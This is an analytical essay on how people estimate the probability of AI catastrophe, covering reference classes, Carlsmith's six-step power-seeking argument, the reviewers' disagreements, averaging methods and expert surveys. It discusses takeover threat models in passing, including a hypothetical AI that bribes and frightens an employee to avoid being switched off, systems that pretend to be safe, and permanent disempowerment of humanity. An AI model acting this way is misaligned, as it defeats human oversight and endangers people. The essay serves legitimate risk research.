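Forecasters often begin with a reference class even when the match is imperfect. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends that planners look up what similar projects ended up costing, because planners who work only from their own plans tend to underestimate costs. The paper also gives two warnings that apply to an AI catastrophe. A good reference class is harder to find when a project uses new technology, and the method may miss extreme outcomes without precedent.

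Steinhardt's data offer several candidates, and the naive forecast changes enormously with the choice.

| Reference class | What happened | Implied chance in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | None has directly killed 1% of humanity within a decade | Very low |
| Events that kill a tenth of humanity | About 0.2% a year | 5% |
| Species in general | About one extinction per species per million years | 0.0025% |
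| Mammals from 50,000 to 10,000 years ago, counting years | 34% died out | 0.03% |
| The same mammals, counting species | 34% died out | 34%, but with no deadline |

The last two rows describe the same extinctions, which happened while humans were spreading into Australia and the Americas. The risk to a species was tiny if each year counts as a trial, but about one in three if each species gets only one trial. A changing climate also contributed. Nearly all the largest mammals there disappeared, while those in Africa, which had evolved alongside humans, did much better. Because the risk varied so much, a forecaster using this class for AI would have to know which of these mammals people most resemble.

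Conquests may be closer to the AI case in that both sides are intelligent. By many estimates, the indigenous population of the Americas fell by around 90% after Europeans arrived. But Steinhardt points out that disease killed far more people there than war did, and many other conquerors replaced the rulers and left most of the population alive. Industrial accidents suggest a lower risk. Even the highest estimates of deaths from the 1975 collapse of China's Banqiao dam, at over 200,000, are less than 0.01% of humanity.

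Steinhardt counts past events to estimate a 5% chance that some event will kill a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years, and he expects AI to add 10 percentage points. He finds some reason for calm in the history of technology, because the mere arrival of a new technology has never caused a catastrophe of that size. Epidemics and wars have, and he thinks AI shares features with both. Epidemics spread by copying themselves, and AI systems can copy themselves too. Wars involve large groups acting together, and developers may be able to train AI systems to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. The 10 points he adds for AI, two-thirds of the total, are based on his judgment of how much these similarities matter rather than on a count of past events.

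Steinhardt also asks whether years are the right unit for measuring how often catastrophes happen. World GDP has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous 1,900 years. If catastrophes kept pace with economic growth, they would have become far more frequent, and he doesn't see this in the data. Nobody can yet check this for AI, where the right unit might be years, computing power or the number of agents at work.

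He still defends base rates because using them forces people to say what is new about the present. That seems right. A forecaster who starts at 5% and ends at 15% has at least shown that the disagreement should be about the adjustment, though the reference class cannot settle that disagreement.

### Nothing holds still

There is no equation like the demographers' bookkeeping equation that connects today's AI failures with a future catastrophe. If reports of reward hacking doubled next year, the reason might be that models had become more dangerous, or that developers had become better at catching it.

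Better data would help only partly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who broadly agreed that generic benchmarks are a poor basis for estimating risk. A benchmark can show that a model is able to find software flaws, but the harm depends on who uses the model and how good the defenses are. Incident records also have gaps. For example, the standard databases of software vulnerabilities don't usually record whether AI played a part.

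*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates AI risk by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from a success. For cyberattacks, analysts can compare all three with observed cases and correct their estimates. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never succeeded in modern times, so analysts have to estimate how a hypothetical attacker would do at each step. The risk of catastrophe from a misspecified objective is even harder to estimate, because the system that would cause it may not exist yet.

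AI also changes so quickly that a safety test from 2020 is nearly useless for judging a current model. Jackson and colleagues add that as more attackers use AI, researchers will find it harder to learn how often attacks succeed without it, which is the baseline they need for comparison.

Assessing a risk can also change it, because a frightening estimate may lead to greater efforts at prevention, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) note in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of estimates of existential risks. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers would misread the new year's date, companies spent huge sums on repairs, and little went wrong. That outcome doesn't show whether the warnings were exaggerated or the repairs worked.

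For asteroids, scientists can calculate the risk without prevention and then subtract the effect of prevention. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that AI has no such baseline. Companies already work on making their systems controllable because customers want products that do what they ask, so it is unrealistic to forecast AI risk as if nobody worked on safety.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

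Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of AI catastrophe to restrict what people may do, for example by limiting the release of open AI models. They don't object to such forecasts as research or as a help to private decisions. They argue that a government owes an explanation to the people it burdens, and that "a forecaster said 10%" is not a sufficient one. They think forecasters have only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and that all three fail for AI.

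Induction, or reasoning from past cases, fails because there is no reference class of similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. A Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but forecasters could still compare it with other countries' exits from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI is much less like any past event. Past accidents and extinctions provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it.

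Deduction means calculating a probability from a theory, as physics allows for asteroid impacts. AI risk depends on technical progress and on governments, and nobody has a reliable theory of either. Some researchers have used the brain's computing power to estimate how much human-level AI needs, but that estimate can't be used to predict whether people would keep control of such a system.

That leaves subjective judgment, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that P(doom) has no standard method of calculation. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

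Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show which forecasters to trust about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet reliably showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

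These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get luckier. Roughly 100,000 questions would be enough if they answered the same ones, and about a thousand if all the questions concerned events with a probability below 1%. Overestimating rare risks is therefore detectable, though detecting it takes deliberate effort. The other part of their objection is harder to answer. A forecaster who does well on a thousand rare events, such as eruptions of particular volcanoes, may still have no special knowledge of AI, and nobody will be left to score the forecast if humanity dies out.

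Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who find AI frighteningly powerful are more likely to study it, and because some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty on forecasters who give 0% to something that happens. They set aside possible reasons for underestimation because, they say, the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI.

Forecasters who defend such numbers reply that people who refuse to give a probability still make claims about the future, but in words like "negligible," which different readers take to mean very different things. Stating beliefs as numbers can also reveal contradictions that would go unnoticed in words. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted attack shut down the power grid, and thinks such an attack has a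 1% chance. These beliefs contradict each other, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate.

Defenders can also point to accurate forecasts of unusual events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while some commentators were still confident that it wouldn't. Russia invaded on February 24. This is some evidence that judgment can work without an obvious reference class. But those forecasters had advantages that people forecasting extinction by 2100 lack: they could see troops gathering at a border, they knew of many earlier invasions, and they got their answer within weeks.

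If estimates are so unreliable that nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify 0.001% either, as another comment on the essay argues. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgment about probabilities themselves when they say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Their argument about the burden of proof may be a good reason for governments to hesitate before restricting anybody, but it is a principle about the use of power and gives no evidence that the risk is low.

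The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that risk managers often have to work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* before it broke apart in 1986 had no large statistical trials to support them either. How a government should act on such probabilities is a separate question from whether they are accurate.

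### How other existential risks compare

Other existential risks share this problem. GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so past events cannot be used directly to measure them. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods for rigor, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness, and every method scored low on at least one of these. About 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

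Having a model doesn't guarantee that estimates will agree. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, yet the results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Most published estimates for AI differ by much less. Severe solar storms leave physical traces and have happened in modern times, but one researcher could only place their probability "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely."

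AI is among the hardest catastrophic risks to estimate. Asteroid impacts are among the easiest, because the physics is well understood and astronomers have made thousands of observations. Volcanic eruptions have left a geological record, but experts interpret it differently. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics depend on human decisions, as AI risk does, but the weapons and many of the pathogens already exist, so analysts know much more about what they could do.

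Beard, Rowe and Fox accept in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), a reply to a critic, that the easier methods also tend to be weaker. They would like to see several methods used more, including the Delphi technique, which they recommended especially for AI because simple opinion surveys were so common there. MIT's study of AI risks has since used it. Delphi should remove some careless answers, but it cannot make up for missing observations.

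Beard and colleagues also discuss near misses, which can add evidence when the event itself is too rare to count. This works very well for asteroids. The Earth covers about 1/3,600 of the area of the disk inside the Moon's orbit, so astronomers can count the asteroids that pass through that disk and estimate how many would hit, with a small correction for gravity. The attack on Hugging Face may have been a near miss of some kind, but nobody knows whether one in ten such incidents would lead to a catastrophe or one in ten million.

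## Estimating the risk by multiplying the steps of the argument

Nobody can count past AI catastrophes, but a catastrophe would need several things to happen first, and people can judge those one at a time. They estimate how likely each step is and multiply the results. For two steps the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose a train has a 50% chance of running late, and a traveler on a late train has a 40% chance of missing the last ferry. The chance that both happen is 20%. The 40% has to be the chance of missing the ferry when the train is late, which is higher than the chance on a normal day.

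Engineers also multiply the probabilities of a series of steps to estimate risks at power plants, but they can test many of the parts. In the estimates for an AI catastrophe, every probability is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief that a step holds.

### Six steps to a catastrophe

The best-known chain of steps comes from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly well what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each step would happen by 2070, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

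| Step | Credence, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
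| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The steps about power-seeking cover only power-seeking caused by a problem with the systems' objectives. The 5% estimate is therefore closer to the risk from misspecified objectives than most P(doom) figures, which also include misuse. But it also includes systems that learned a bad goal from a good reward, and it leaves out catastrophes in which a misaligned system never seeks power.

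Carlsmith gave the alignment step only 40% partly because he thought training might remove most tendencies to seek power, even if it couldn't make a system perfectly safe. A system might pretend to be safe, but he considered this a fairly specific behavior that developers would be looking for. On the other hand, a company might use a system it had doubts about because the system was very profitable, or because it feared a rival would get ahead.

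He also put the probability of permanent disempowerment at 40%. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, but it falls far short of ending human control. Governments might well act in time after damage on that scale, though he thought the situation would already look dire.

Doubling the credence for any step doubles the final answer, but only credences of 50% or less can be doubled. If both of the 40% steps are really 80%, the risk is just over 20%, and if both are really 20%, it is 1.3%. Few people could say with confidence whether 20%, 40% or 80% is right for a step that nobody has ever observed.

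When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He reported that his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new probabilities for the individual steps.

The first two steps look much more likely now than they did in 2021. Companies have strong incentives to build AI agents that make plans, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack were skilled enough to hack into another company's servers. Setting both steps to 100% and keeping the other credences the same gives a risk of about 10%. So a person's estimate can double even if they haven't changed their mind about how hard alignment is. But the later credences might also need to change, since there is less time to prepare if powerful AI arrives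 early.

### How the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the argument and give their own probabilities. Twelve of them let it publish their overall estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Half of the twelve were at 2% or below, and five were above the original 5%. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters about the same steps, and their median overall estimate was 1%.

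| Person or group | Possible | Incentives | Alignment much harder | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
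| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the software engineer both estimated the risk at about 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build these systems by 2070, whereas the engineer expected them but thought people would prevent the very expensive failures. If somebody built such a system tomorrow and both kept their other credences, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17%, while the engineer's would stay below 3%. A single P(doom) from each would have hidden this difference, which determines what evidence should change their minds.

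The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. They gave only a 5% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into permanent disempowerment, compared with his 40%. He changed his view only a little, because their written arguments did not persuade him and he was unsure how much to trust their record on questions this far in the future.

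Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2%, not the 1% in the last column. The median answer to each question can come from a different person, so the six medians may not describe any one forecaster's view. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, partly because he distrusted long chains of steps.

### Steps that depend on one another

Suppose people are either careless or careful about AI, with equal chances, and nobody knows which. If they are careless, each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. If they are careful, each has a 50% chance. The risk of catastrophe is

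(0.9⁶ + 0.5⁶) / 2 = 27%

An analyst who instead averages the two possibilities at each step gets 70% every time and an overall estimate of 0.7⁶, or about 12%, which is less than half the true risk.

Multiplying is still the right method, but the chance is 70% only for the first step. If that step happens, people are more likely to be the careless kind, so the chance of the second step rises to 76%. The chances of the remaining four steps are 81%, 84%, 87% and 88%, and the product of all six is 27%.

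Most people find it hard to reason this way. To judge the disempowerment step, a reviewer has to imagine a world in which companies have already used dangerous systems and let them do a trillion dollars of damage. People in such a world have probably handled AI badly in other ways too. A reviewer who pictures today's world with one disaster added will estimate too low a probability.

One step can also make another less likely. A trillion-dollar disaster, for example, might frighten governments into banning the most dangerous systems, which would reduce the chance of disempowerment. Other steps may be largely unrelated. In an exchange with one of his reviewers, Carlsmith saw no strong connection between how hard alignment is and when powerful AI arrives. He thought very fast AI progress and a generally incompetent response from society were more plausible shared causes.

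### Do long chains make the answer too low?

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage and multiplied these to get an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who gets through the first few stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the later chances should have been higher than 50%.

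Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People may fail to update each stage's probability on the success of the earlier stages. They hesitate to give any stage a very high probability, so adding stages lowers the final estimate even when the stages are nearly certain. They may also overlook ways for the conclusion to be true when one of the stages is false.

Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected that splitting an argument into more steps, as the six-step argument does, can lower the estimate. If people tend to answer 50% to every question, they will get less than 2% from six steps and 12.5% from three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith had foreseen the problem and included a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. But he deliberately made the two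 versions agree, so the shorter one is a weak check.

Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the same three steps, or 77% overall. Because the steps are the same, none of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% comes directly from the number of steps. Very little of it comes from their disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive. Combining Soares's figure for that step with Carlsmith's for the other two gives 6%, while combining Carlsmith's figure for that step with Soares's for the other two gives 59%. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is and whether people would survive a failure to achieve it.

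On survival, Soares expected little useful warning. He thought an AI system that could get 90% of the way to designing a lethal nanomachine would have much less than 90% of the impact of one that could finish the design, so systems might go from fairly harmless to unstoppable quite suddenly. Carlsmith replied that people could say the same about aircraft, since a machine either flies or doesn't, yet the first planes flew only hundreds of feet and crossing the Atlantic took years of further improvement. Dividing the argument into steps is useful even to someone who distrusts the probability they multiply to, because it led Soares and Carlsmith to a disagreement that evidence about AI progress could help settle.

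Soares also wanted people to estimate the chance that humanity survives, by listing everything that would have to go right. If survival needs three things and each has a 50% chance, the risk of catastrophe is 87.5%. Here the same reluctance to give extreme probabilities makes the risk look very high. Carlsmith objected that humanity might not need all three to survive, for example if alignment turned out to be easy enough for a fairly incompetent research community to solve.

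The number of steps in the argument should match the number of separate things that have to happen. Carlsmith's example of an argument that needs several steps is a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and soon afterwards get struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Stating that prediction as a single step would not make it more likely. For AI, people disagree about what the separate things are.

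### Are the credences too high?

David Thorstad makes the opposite complaint in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, arguing that well-known estimates of existential risk, including Carlsmith's, are much higher than the arguments for them justify. In his review, he asked for a stronger positive case for instrumental convergence and doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent.

His credences of 0.1% for the alignment step and 0.5% for disempowerment together reduce his estimate by a factor of 200,000. His other four credences alone would give about 4%. So nearly all his difference from the other reviewers comes from these two steps, and on both he thinks the people who predict trouble have not argued for it convincingly.

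A reader who finds the argument for a step weak still has to assign the step a probability, and multiplying the steps doesn't provide a starting point. The reader might stay near 50% if the step seems like an ordinary open question, or far below 1% if it seems like an extraordinary claim. "AI systems will permanently disempower humanity" sounds extraordinary to most people, while "People will fail to keep control of agents much more capable than themselves" sounds much less so, although it describes nearly the same event.

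A credence of 0.1% also needs support. The Hugging Face attack is hard to reconcile with near certainty that developers will easily avoid unwanted power-seeking. But it doesn't establish Carlsmith's alignment step, which requires safe systems to be *much harder* to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to use. OpenAI's standard ChatGPT setup protected against such attacks, which is some evidence that the extra difficulty is modest, at least for present models.

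Carlsmith shared some of Thorstad's general worry. He felt that his argument described "a very specific way things could go," and that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He tried to allow for both problems in his credences, but he wasn't sure how well he had succeeded.

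### Routes that the chain leaves out

The product of the six steps is the probability of one route to catastrophe, so the total risk from AI must be at least as high. Carlsmith mentions other routes, involving systems that people release by accident, that they build out of curiosity without strong incentives, or that seek power without having all three of the properties he describes. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking routes of this kind.

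Other routes involve human intentions or no single dangerous system. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts every possible case in which AI leads to the death of all or nearly all people by who, if anyone, intended to kill them. The deaths are either unintentional or intended by a state, an institution such as a company, one or a few individuals, or an AI system. Every case fits at least one of these five categories, and a case that fits several goes into the first one that fits.

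They tell a story for each category. In the story about states, rival governments program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically whenever an enemy crosses a line, and small clashes grow into a world war that no leader can stop. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments vaccinates its own staff and then releases a pathogen. In the story about individuals, people who want humanity to die out rehearse an attack in a realistic simulation until it works. Carlsmith's chain excludes all three stories because in them people use AI for violence, and nothing has to be wrong with the AI's objective.

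The story about AI's own intentions is much closer to his chain of steps. In it, a social media system worries that people might switch it off, so it bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a more general AI. The two systems take over the internet, win a war and eventually use the remaining people as raw material.

The unintentional story is harder to classify. In it, robots gain legal rights, do nearly all the work and become most of the customers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve. This resembles the town whose program cut the water supply, since profit leaves out something people need to live. But no single system has to seize power, and much of the change is legal and even popular. Two people could agree that this story is 5% likely and still disagree about whether to count it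 as a risk from misspecified objectives.

Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, so their list can't show how much the chain underestimates the total risk. The list also leaves out futures in which people survive but have no power, which Carlsmith's estimate includes.

The step about a trillion dollars of damage has a related problem. Participants at a workshop on the argument found that this step fitted some scenarios badly, because an AI system might gain power quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, or people might give it power voluntarily, without any great disaster first. Carlsmith thought that basically any existential catastrophe would include that much damage. That is true if the catastrophe itself counts, but then the step no longer guarantees that people would get a warning beforehand.

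### How averaging changes the answer

Nine of the twelve reviewers gave credences for all six steps. Their answers produce very different group estimates depending on how an analyst combines them.

| How to combine the nine reviewers | Risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Multiply each reviewer's steps, then take the average | 11% |
| Average each step across reviewers, then multiply | 5.6% |
| Multiply each reviewer's steps, then take the median | 3.5% |
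| Multiply each reviewer's steps, then take the geometric mean | 1.2% |

The ordinary average of the reviewers' products is about twice the product of their average steps because reviewers who gave high credences for one step tended to give high credences for others. For two steps, x and y, the relationship is

average of xy = (average of x) × (average of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance is positive when x and y tend to be high together. Averaging each step before multiplying leaves it out.

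The geometric mean of nine numbers is the ninth root of their product, so it is very sensitive to numbers near zero. Without Thorstad's answer, the geometric mean of the other eight reviewers' answers is 4.7%. Including his lowers it to 1.2%, and if he had answered zero, it would be zero whatever the others answered.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) arrives at a much lower estimate than the people surveyed for it gave. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their credences on six steps similar to Carlsmith's. The questions assumed that somebody had invented artificial general intelligence, and they set no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

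Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random person's answer to every question and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, around one in twenty was 50% or higher, and the geometric mean was 1.6%. Bates concluded that people had been overestimating the risk because they had ignored how uncertain each step is.

The distribution is real, but the probability of catastrophe is its ordinary average, not 1.6%. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a planet faces a 0.1% risk or a 40% risk. The geometric mean of the two risks is 2%. But among 2,000 such planets, about 1,000 face the low risk and have about one catastrophe in total, while the other 1,000 have about 400. The ordinary average is therefore about 20%, and someone on one of these planets who doesn't know how the coin landed should use that figure.

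The ordinary average of the simulations must also be close to the original 18.7%, because the simulations draw each answer independently. The uncertainty made low results more common, but it also produced some very high ones, which offset the low ones in the average.

Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why people have seen no signs of aliens. It works well there because the paper estimates the chance that there are no other civilizations, and the average number of civilizations is a poor guide to that chance. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy has 10 billion other civilizations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but there would be a 50% chance of none. For AI, the aim is to estimate how likely one event is, and that probability is the average of the possible risks.

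Another problem is that picking answers independently can combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of everything else. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps depend on one another. If people who gave high answers to one question also tended to give high answers to others, as the nine reviewers did, keeping each person's answers together would raise the average above 18.7%.

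An interactive model built on Carlsmith's steps shows the effect of averaging. Users can enter their own credences or choose a reviewer's, and they can replace each credence with a range. Starting from Carlsmith's figures, wider ranges lower the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but barely change the mean. If users instead assume that catastrophe will happen unless people solve six problems, wider ranges raise the median. Being less sure of the inputs can't make the world both safer and more dangerous, so the change in the median is a poor guide to the risk.

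The model also lets users combine the result with broader considerations. One is that past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, in some cases because people acted on the warnings. Another is that humans have displaced many less intelligent species. People who discussed the model recommended giving these considerations as much weight as the six steps. If somebody thought the considerations pointed to a 1% risk and the steps gave 5%, equal weights would give 3%. This is a sensible way to include doubts about the whole chain, but the weights are also credences, and nobody has past cases to check them against.

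### The chance that every way of surviving fails

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the ways in which humanity could survive. Scientists might never manage to build extremely powerful AI. Humanity might ban it. Powerful systems might have goals that leave people alone. Or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy them. Any one of these is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

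risk = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

where each s is the chance that one way of surviving works if the earlier ones have failed. At 50% each, the risk is 6.25%. At 10% each it is 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%, which is 6,561 times lower.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is at least 5%. If the chance that nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI, for either of the first two reasons, is at most 80%, then the chance that somebody does is at least 20%. Keeping the total risk below 5% then requires more than 75% confidence that good goals or good oversight would save humanity. They think this much confidence is hard to justify because both face difficulties. For example, humans and powerful AI systems might compete for resources, and the systems may resent or resist human efforts to control them.

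Someone could reasonably have that confidence about the next few decades, but the paper considers a few thousand years. If oversight had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing each year, it would have a 98% chance of lasting 25 years but only a 14% chance of lasting 2,000. The paper's 5% and Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 are therefore estimates of different risks. The paper's estimate also includes misuse by terrorists and futures in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives.

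Starting from survival means that an optimist has to say which of the four ways to survive will work and why. But it still has the problem with long chains, because catastrophe requires several things to happen together, as it does in Carlsmith's argument. Adding a fifth way to survive, with a 50% chance of working, would cut the 6.25% to about 3%. The paper allows for other ways to survive but leaves readers to add them.

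The four can also interfere with one another. In one of the paper's examples, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no disaster occurs, nobody bans more powerful systems, and ten years later one of them gets around the same technology and destroys humanity. Better oversight in 2030 made a ban less likely, so treating the two as independent would underestimate the risk.

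## Estimating the risk by asking experts, forecasters and AI models

Carlsmith's reviewers gave a probability for each step of one argument. It is much more common to ask people for the final probability and let them reach it however they like, which researchers call elicitation. This takes little effort and can cover every route to catastrophe at once, and it produces most newspaper figures on AI and extinction. In 2026 alone, the answers ranged from 0.01% for the next 12 months to 70% for the next three years.

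### How elicitation works

Anyone who runs a survey has to choose whom to ask, write the question and combine the answers. Ideally they also find out later who was right.

Estimates of the risk can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event at Harvard, the audience put the chance of AI causing human extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered almost the same question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, but that may not explain the whole gap, because the organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

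The estimate also depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose five experts answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 5% and 40%. The median, 0.3%, describes a typical expert, but the two most worried experts raise the mean to 9.1%. Among the researchers surveyed in 2023, the median was 5%, less than a third of the mean.

To check accuracy, organizers usually compute a Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

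(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and the average over a few hundred questions shows fairly well who is good at this.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 against the outcome in time to use it. Some organizers therefore ask forecasters to predict the other participants' answers, and reward the closest predictions. This gives forecasters a reason to take the question seriously, but the whole panel can still agree on a wrong answer.

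The wording of a question can also confuse readers. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported that experts gave a 23% probability to rapid AI progress by 2030. It corrected the report after readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the experts had been asked to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched the "rapid" scenario. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, would also have answered 23%.

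### The 2022 tournament and the 2023 debate

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on particular dangers. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause the death of a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at about 2% and 0.38%, and few participants changed their minds over months of debate.

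The superforecasters seem to have expected AI to develop slowly. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* puts their predictions about hardware costs, spending and better algorithms into researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when AI will transform the world. With their inputs, the median date is around 2090. Cotra's own median in 2020 was 2050, which she later moved to 2040. If transformative AI arrives in 2090, it has only ten years to cause a catastrophe before the forecasts' deadline of 2100, so the superforecasters' optimism may have come partly from expecting AI to arrive late.

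In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, half of them concerned about AI and half skeptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that they spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. At the end, the median concerned participant put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%.

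The organizers then looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides' forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. When the organizers matched concerned participants with skeptics, the median pair's forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, and participants expected the answer to one of the top questions to close about 1.2 points of that gap. Both sides therefore expected to keep disagreeing after several more years of evidence. The gap narrowed when participants considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, which suggests that many skeptics doubted that the danger would come soon more than they doubted that it existed.

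### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing an outcome as bad as human extinction.

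AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey used four versions of the question, three with a median answer of 5% and one with a median of 10%. One of the 5% versions asked whether "future AI advances" would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 10% version asked whether people's inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause that outcome. Different researchers saw the two versions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but mentioning loss of control apparently made the danger easier to picture, and it doubled the median estimate.

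The effect on dates was even larger in the same survey. The researchers' median estimate for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2047. Their estimate for when machines could fill every occupation was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. The estimates also change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the 2047 date was 2060 in the survey a year earlier.

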